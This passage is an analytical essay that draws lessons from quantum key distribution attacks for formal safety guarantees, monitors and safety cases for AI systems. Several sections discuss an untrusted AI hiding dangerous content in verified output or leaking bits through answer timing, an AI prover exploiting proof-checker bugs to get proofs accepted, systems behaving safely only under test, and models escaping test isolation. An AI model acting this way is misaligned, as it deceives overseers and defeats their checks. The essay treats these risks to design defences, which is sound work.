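then R ⊆ S, so whatever really happens is safe. The verifier proves the second inclusion. The first is a claim about the world.

Suppose a furnace stays between 20 and 40 degrees, but the model used in the safety proof only guarantees that it stays below 50. If the safety limit is 60, the proof succeeds even though the model is imprecise. If the limit is 45, the proof fails even though the furnace is safe. Interval bounds have the same weakness in neural network verification. But if the furnace can reach 70 when someone blocks a vent, and the model leaves out the vent, the proof for a limit of 60 still succeeds but is worthless, because the real furnace can exceed that limit.

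QKD is a good test of this reply. In the standard detector model, M contained only detectors with a fixed efficiency and a fixed rate of false clicks. A blinded detector was outside M, so the first inclusion was false. Many researchers responded by describing the detectors in more detail, for instance by allowing for mismatched efficiencies. Each new description was closer to the device but still left out things Eve could do, such as damaging a component with a laser after somebody had measured it.

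Measurement-device-independent QKD was more successful. Its proof makes no assumption about the detectors, which enlarges M in the formula to include every possible detector behaviour, so no discovery about detectors can make the first inclusion false. The HACMS engineers did much the same with the camera software, since their argument didn't depend on what that software would do.

QKD supports Ammann's logic, but it also suggests trusting over-approximations that put no limit on what a part may do, because they can't be wrong about that part. A limit such as "this part stays below 50" depends on a measurement, and an adversary may be able to change what was measured.

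Dropping an assumption works only if the second inclusion still holds. Alice and Bob can distrust the measuring station because they check its announcements against bits that only they know. The helicopter's mission software could check the camera's data before using it. Without an independent check like these, a larger M makes the proof impossible. If a model allows users to do anything with a chatbot's advice, almost no advice is provably safe. Ammann accepts this and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. She suggests using it for electricity grids and supply chains, which scientists understand fairly well.

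Some of her examples show that a simple model can be useful but don't establish that it is sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot won matches against people. But a robot can win a match even if it loses the points where the springs are wrong, whereas a single such error in a model can invalidate a proof's guarantee.

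In a more ambitious example, Ammann proposes to prove that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any match might let it in. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Catching every virus that can infect people depends on having a complete list of human surface proteins and a model of each interaction that errs on the side of caution. Even then, the check would only rule out infection, not other harms such as a sequence that codes for a poison.

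**Limiting what the AI can choose.** Ammann also considers an AI system that hides something dangerous in a solution that passes verification. The proposed defence is to prove that only one solution is acceptable. The system can then only give that solution or decline, and that choice carries at most one bit of information. If there were 1,023 acceptable solutions, the system would have 1,024 options, including declining, and its choice could carry log₂(1,024), or 10 bits.

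This idea is attractive because, as in measurement-device-independent QKD, nobody has to describe what happens inside the untrusted part. But if the system can also decide when to answer, the timing becomes a side channel. With one acceptable solution and 63 possible moments to give it, there are 64 outcomes, which can carry up to 6 bits. The designers would have to fix the time of the answer or include it in the calculation.

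It may be impossible to prove that a system will stay safe for a year. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, trusted controller can take over. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the system will stay in a condition from which the simpler controller can recover. This is a much smaller problem, but the model still has to be correct about which conditions are recoverable.

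### Why AI is harder

Everybody in QKD now agrees on a one-line definition of security, but researchers took more than twenty years after BB84 to settle on it. Harm has no comparable definition. Ammann replies that a specification needn't capture everything people value, because it can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, and people can inspect the list. That is a fair answer for a power grid, but specifications contained errors even in the software studies, where the programmers knew exactly what they wanted. QKD's record probably understates the risk of specification errors for AI.

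An AI agent's environment is also more open than Alice's laboratory. Eve's main way into the laboratory is a fibre, which Alice can fit with filters and isolators. An AI agent that reads email and uses the internet takes in text from anybody, and its actions affect people and machines that no model describes in full. Tom Dietterich, a critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would require knowing exactly how uncertain to be.

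Alice and Bob can also stop if the error rate is too high. They throw away the key and lose only time. A system that runs a power grid can't simply switch itself off, which is why the trusted backup controller matters so much in Ammann's design.

The greatest difference is that the AI system might itself look for gaps, whereas in most QKD attacks the equipment is passive and the adversary is outside. The nearest parallel is the memory attack on device-independent QKD, in which devices that the adversary built leak old keys. Researchers still have no complete defence against it. An AI system can cause a similar problem without being malicious, if it pursues a task hard enough to find a route that the designers overlooked, as the Claude models did when testers wrongly assumed that their test systems were isolated.

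This could affect the proofs themselves. CompCert relies on the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) cite an estimate that about one critical bug a year has been found in Coq. One past bug let a user prove a false statement by defining a data type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé consider the danger to CompCert small, because its designers wouldn't exploit such a bug on purpose and are very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

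That argument no longer holds if an AI system writes the proof and its training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted, because the system might find the bug and use it. Coq's separate checker provides some protection, and a developer could require several independently written checkers to accept each proof. The AI would then need a flaw in all of them. But they would all still accept a correct proof of the wrong specification.

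### Why AI may be easier

No two photon detectors are identical, and each one changes with age, temperature and bright light. Software, including the weights of a neural network, can be copied exactly, and anyone can compare short digital fingerprints to check that a copy matches the one an evaluator verified. The hardware may still round numbers differently, as the attacks on neural network verifiers showed, but developers can often specify the arithmetic in advance.

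The people who run an AI system can also inspect its internals. They can record every intermediate value without disturbing the computation, and rerun it with the same inputs. QKD researchers, by contrast, had to shine lasers at sealed components to find out how they behaved. But people can read a network's numbers without understanding them. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, far beyond what formal tools can usefully verify. For now, this access mostly helps with the software around the model.

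Software is also easier to repair. When ID Quantique's hardware couldn't switch between two efficiencies, the company had to settle for a weaker fix. A software developer can send a corrected program to every user in a day and run the proof again on the new version.

Proofs are also getting much easier to produce. In early 2025, Ammann noted that automated provers' scores on a benchmark of mathematical problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By October 2026, language models had written most of a complete formal proof of BB84's security. Work that once took specialists years may soon be routine, and developers could then extend proofs to parts of a system that they used to trust without proof.

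Processor design provides an example. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, steal secrets by exploiting how processors guess what a program will do next. Earlier verification of processors had missed the problem because the models described what a processor computes but not what its timing reveals. *Granite* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs that a processor meets a "leakage contract", which states what an observer may learn from how the processor runs. People still have to trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long, and models of the memory and the outside world, but they no longer have to trust the processor's detailed design. The theorem now covers a side channel that earlier proofs left out, though it still doesn't cover radio emissions, which depend on the physical chip.

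Making proofs easier to produce helps less with the first inclusion, R ⊆ M, because no proof can show that a list of cases is complete. AI can still suggest missing cases, and Ammann expects it to help experts write and criticise world models. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will need another way to deal with the risks.

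### Which conclusions carry over

QKD researchers did not draw conclusions about AI from their attacks, so these are inferences, and some are much better supported than others.

The best-supported conclusion is that when a guarantee with a sound proof fails, the fault usually lies in something the theorem takes for granted. This happened in quantum optics, Bluetooth, compilers and distributed systems, so it doesn't depend on anything special about photons. It also happened with the AI guarantees that researchers broke by exploiting rounding errors and duplicate filters. Anyone testing a guarantee about an AI system should probably spend most of their effort on what the proof takes for granted.

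Removing an assumption also seems safer than refining it, because HACMS found the same thing with software. For AI, this favours designs that treat the model as untrusted and check what it produces. Proofs written by an AI are good candidates for this approach, since they can be checked without knowing how the AI found them. Plans for an electricity grid are weaker candidates, because checking them relies on a world model. Nobody has a suitable check for open-ended advice.

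The rate of successful attacks on QKD does not carry over to AI, so it does not show that formal guarantees about AI are bound to fail. QKD has seen roughly one new attack a year because its hardware is hard to characterise and harder to replace. Verified software has a better record, and HACMS shows that a guarantee can hold up against skilled attackers when the critical part is small and the rest is isolated.

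QKD's most powerful repair also has no AI equivalent. In device-independent QKD, a Bell test limits what an eavesdropper can know, whoever built the devices, as long as nothing leaks from the laboratories. No known test of an AI system's behaviour gives a similar guarantee. A safe system and one that behaves safely only during the test can give exactly the same answers, so good behaviour can't replace assumptions about what is inside the system.

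## How should a guarantee about a deployed AI system be stated and tested?

Anyone who offers a guarantee about an AI system should publish its assumptions and the evidence for each. Researchers often leave some assumptions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment, such as driverless cars, and labelled each by subject. Of the labels, 54% concerned the model, only 8.5% concerned the sensors or how the system interprets their readings, and few concerned neural networks. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensors without saying so. Detector blinding also exploited an assumption about a sensor, even though a data sheet had already documented that bright light silenced one such detector. Having to write down the evidence for that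 assumption would have given people a reason to read the data sheet.

A good model for such a list is seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, about the verified kernel that protected the HACMS helicopter. It lists about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof assumes are correct. It also lists what users must do themselves, such as verifying the drivers of any device that can write directly to memory. It includes the assumption that the hardware model covers every channel through which secrets could leak, which is known to be false because the model leaves out timing. The page advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first.

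The list explains each assumption but gives little evidence for most of them. A developer of an AI system should also record who tested each assumption, how and when.

### Which system does the guarantee cover?

After the 2010 attacks on QKD, a customer needed to know whether the researchers had tested the commercial version or the university version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety claim about a robot name the versions of the system and the model, the tools it uses and the conditions it works in. The seL4 project publishes a list of verified configurations because its proofs don't establish every property on every processor.

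Users can check a network on their own computer by comparing digital fingerprints. If it runs on someone else's computer, they need remote attestation, in which a trusted party checks what software a distant device is running. Ammann suggests that cryptographic methods could also let a company prove that a certificate belongs to its system without revealing private details, but writes that this needs more research.

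The fingerprint has to cover more than the network's weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system's risks change with further training, additional software and the setting in which people use it. Weights that are harmless in a chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can make payments.

Developers should also state in advance which changes void the guarantee. When QRate added random swapping to its QKD system, it changed the conditions under which the auditors had approved another repair. A guarantee about an AI system can become invalid much sooner. In an example from *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), an AI controller decides to switch off part of a mobile network because traffic is low, and the decision passes a safety check. Before the controller acts, another controller starts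 preparing the network for more traffic. The check was correct, but it has to be repeated just before the shutdown.

### Can a monitor check the assumptions?

A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in use and raises an alarm or switches to a safer controller when a condition fails. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to derive the condition from a proof. Suppose a car is p metres from an obstacle and picks a new velocity v every T seconds, where v is negative if the car is approaching. The monitor checks that

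p + Tv > 0,

which means that the car can't reach the obstacle before its next decision. At 10 metres, with a decision every half second, it may approach at anything less than 20 metres a second. The monitor doesn't need to know how the neural network chose the velocity.

But the monitor does need an accurate distance measurement. If an attacker makes the sensor report 10 metres when the obstacle is 5 metres away, the monitor will allow 15 metres a second, and the car will hit the obstacle. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), earlier guarantees for such monitors assume that measurement errors are either zero or random. An attacker's errors are neither. The detector-current monitors that pulsed blinding defeated in QKD had a related weakness.

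Developers can make a monitor harder to fool by giving it a separate sensor, or by testing the original sensor at unpredictable times, as Shen and Kurtsiefer do with a lamp inside Bob's receiver. They must also make sure the monitor enforces the right limits. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that a monitor and the written safety argument may define those limits differently. For instance, engineers might test a vehicle only where it can see for 100 metres, while its monitor allows it to drive when it can see only 50.

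Monitoring can also reduce the verification needed beforehand. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking a neural controller's certificate during operation, only for the situations the controller might soon reach, because checking every possible situation in advance often takes too much computation.

### Where a proof fits in a safety case

Engineers in many industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims until they have direct evidence for each. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

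A formal proof supports only some of the smaller claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives an example in which engineers use an automated verifier to show that software has a required property. They need to support three claims:

- The formal specification correctly expresses the requirement.
- The verifier found no violation.
- A successful result from this verifier means that there are no violations.

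The verifier's output is evidence for the second claim. In the example, expert opinion supports the other two. Most of the QKD equipment failures would count against a fourth claim, that the real device matches what the verifier analysed.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of several. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of this work for concentrating on release. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Other industries start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made.

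One way to prevent this is to pay outsiders to attack the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers bring in external "safety-case red-teamers" to look for flaws. ID Quantique did something similar when it gave its updated Clavis2 to the team at Waterloo. An AI developer could give outsiders the model, the surrounding software and the list of assumptions, and let them publish what they find.

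Regulators of driverless vehicles have gone further than those of most other AI systems. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, and they must keep monitoring its performance on the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the central element of the draft rules. Under the draft, manufacturers must define the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, and authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests. The draft set no numerical performance threshold.

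### A certified sign reader in a vehicle

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use robustness certificates in the safety case for a driverless shuttle. A camera takes one picture of each road sign, and a neural network labels it. As each picture arrives, the shuttle tries to certify it using interval bounds, which are quick to compute. This example and its probabilities are invented.

According to the theorem, if the bounds rule out a change of label, the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from the camera's picture by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel value. This doesn't show that the label is right, so the manufacturer also has to relate the camera's picture to the clean picture, which is the one a perfect camera would have taken. If the camera's picture has a certificate and is within 8 levels of the clean one, both get the same label, so the shuttle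 can misread the camera's picture only if it would also have misread the clean one. When a picture gets no certificate, the shuttle treats the sign as a possible stop sign and slows down.

The manufacturer can now make a claim about the road: "In daylight and dry weather, on the listed roads, version 12 of the shuttle's software overlooks at most 1 in 10,000 unaltered stop signs, even with camera noise." The word "unaltered" excludes signs with stickers, so another part of the safety case has to cover them.

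| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true and the program computes the bounds correctly | A computer-checked proof, and tests of the program | 99.9% |
| The shuttle runs the verified network, and the bounds allow for its rounding | Fingerprints, and tests on the shuttle's own processor | 99.5% |
| The network misreads at most 1 in 10,000 clean pictures of stop signs | No errors on 39,000 representative test pictures | 98% |
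| The camera never changes a pixel value by more than 8 levels | Measurements of new cameras, but not of old ones | 90% |
| The shuttle slows down whenever a picture has no certificate | Track tests, and a review of the control software | 99% |

The 98% comes from the number of test pictures. If the true error rate were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 39,000 pictures would be about 2% or less. The other figures are judgements.

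If the assumptions are independent, the confidence that all five are true is

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87.

The 87% is the manufacturer's confidence in the argument for the claim, not the share of stop signs that the shuttle detects. If an assumption is false, the shuttle might still meet the target, or it might do much worse.

The total can't exceed 90%, the figure for the camera, however good the proof is. A perfect proof and a perfect program would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the manufacturer instead tested every camera at each service, and this raised confidence in the camera to 99%, the total would rise to about 95%, the same as for five independent assumptions at 99% each.

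The assumptions may not be independent. The same engineers might have checked several of them and made the same mistake each time. But even without independence, the confidence that all of them are true lies between two limits:

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the lowest single confidence.

In the original example, the doubts about the five assumptions are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 1%, so the probability that all five hold is between 86.4% and 90%. If five assumptions are each 99% likely to hold, that probability is between 95% and 99%, and it reaches 99% only if they are all true or all false together. Dependence between assumptions therefore makes little difference when every assumption must hold and the doubts are small.

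A backup adds less protection when it tends to fail in the same cases as the system it backs up. Suppose the shuttle's camera misreads 1 stop sign in 10,000, its map omits 1 in 1,000, and the shuttle stops if either one shows a sign. If the two fail independently, the shuttle overlooks 1 sign in 10 million. But a temporary sign at roadworks may look unusual and also be missing from the map. If every sign that the camera misreads is also missing from the map, the shuttle overlooks 1 in 10,000, and the map adds nothing. For the same reason, it is better to combine a QKD key with a post-quantum key than with a key from a second QKD link that has the same detectors.

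A regulator probably wouldn't accept the claim at 87%. With regular camera tests, an up-to-date map and a duty to report overlooked signs, the claim could reasonably become one part of a safety case under the UN rules. The certificate would show that small amounts of camera noise don't matter, and most of the remaining evidence would come from measurements and road tests.

### Do these demands ask too much?

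Barrett, Fox and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the objection that such demands make guarantees impractical. They examined one small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. They gave the components illustrative confidences of 60–90%, which multiplied to only about 17%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they consider extremely difficult. A complete safety case would have many more components. The method can also penalise careful work, because each additional doubt someone records lowers the total.

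These are good reasons not to treat the total as a precise measurement, but the individual figures still help in deciding what to work on next. In the shuttle example, they show that the manufacturer should test old cameras before spending more on the proof. Leaving out a doubt would raise the total without making the shuttle safer.

The effort required is a more serious problem. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, acknowledge that evidence takes a lot of work to produce and is difficult to keep consistent as a system changes. Their method turns written requirements into formal statements, runs the verification tools and puts the results into the safety case automatically. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for AI systems. Both should reduce the work of renewing a guarantee after an update, but neither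 can measure how a camera ages.

The objection that the resulting claims are too weak is partly right. "Overlooks at most 1 in 10,000 unaltered stop signs in daylight" is much less impressive than "provably safe". But the broader claim would rest on the same evidence and leave out the conditions, as "unconditional security" did for QKD. If a claim excludes rain, a transport company can keep the shuttle in the depot on wet days. For a general-purpose chatbot, developers may find no formal claim that is both useful and believable. They can still test the chatbot and restrict what it can do, but they shouldn't call the result a guarantee.
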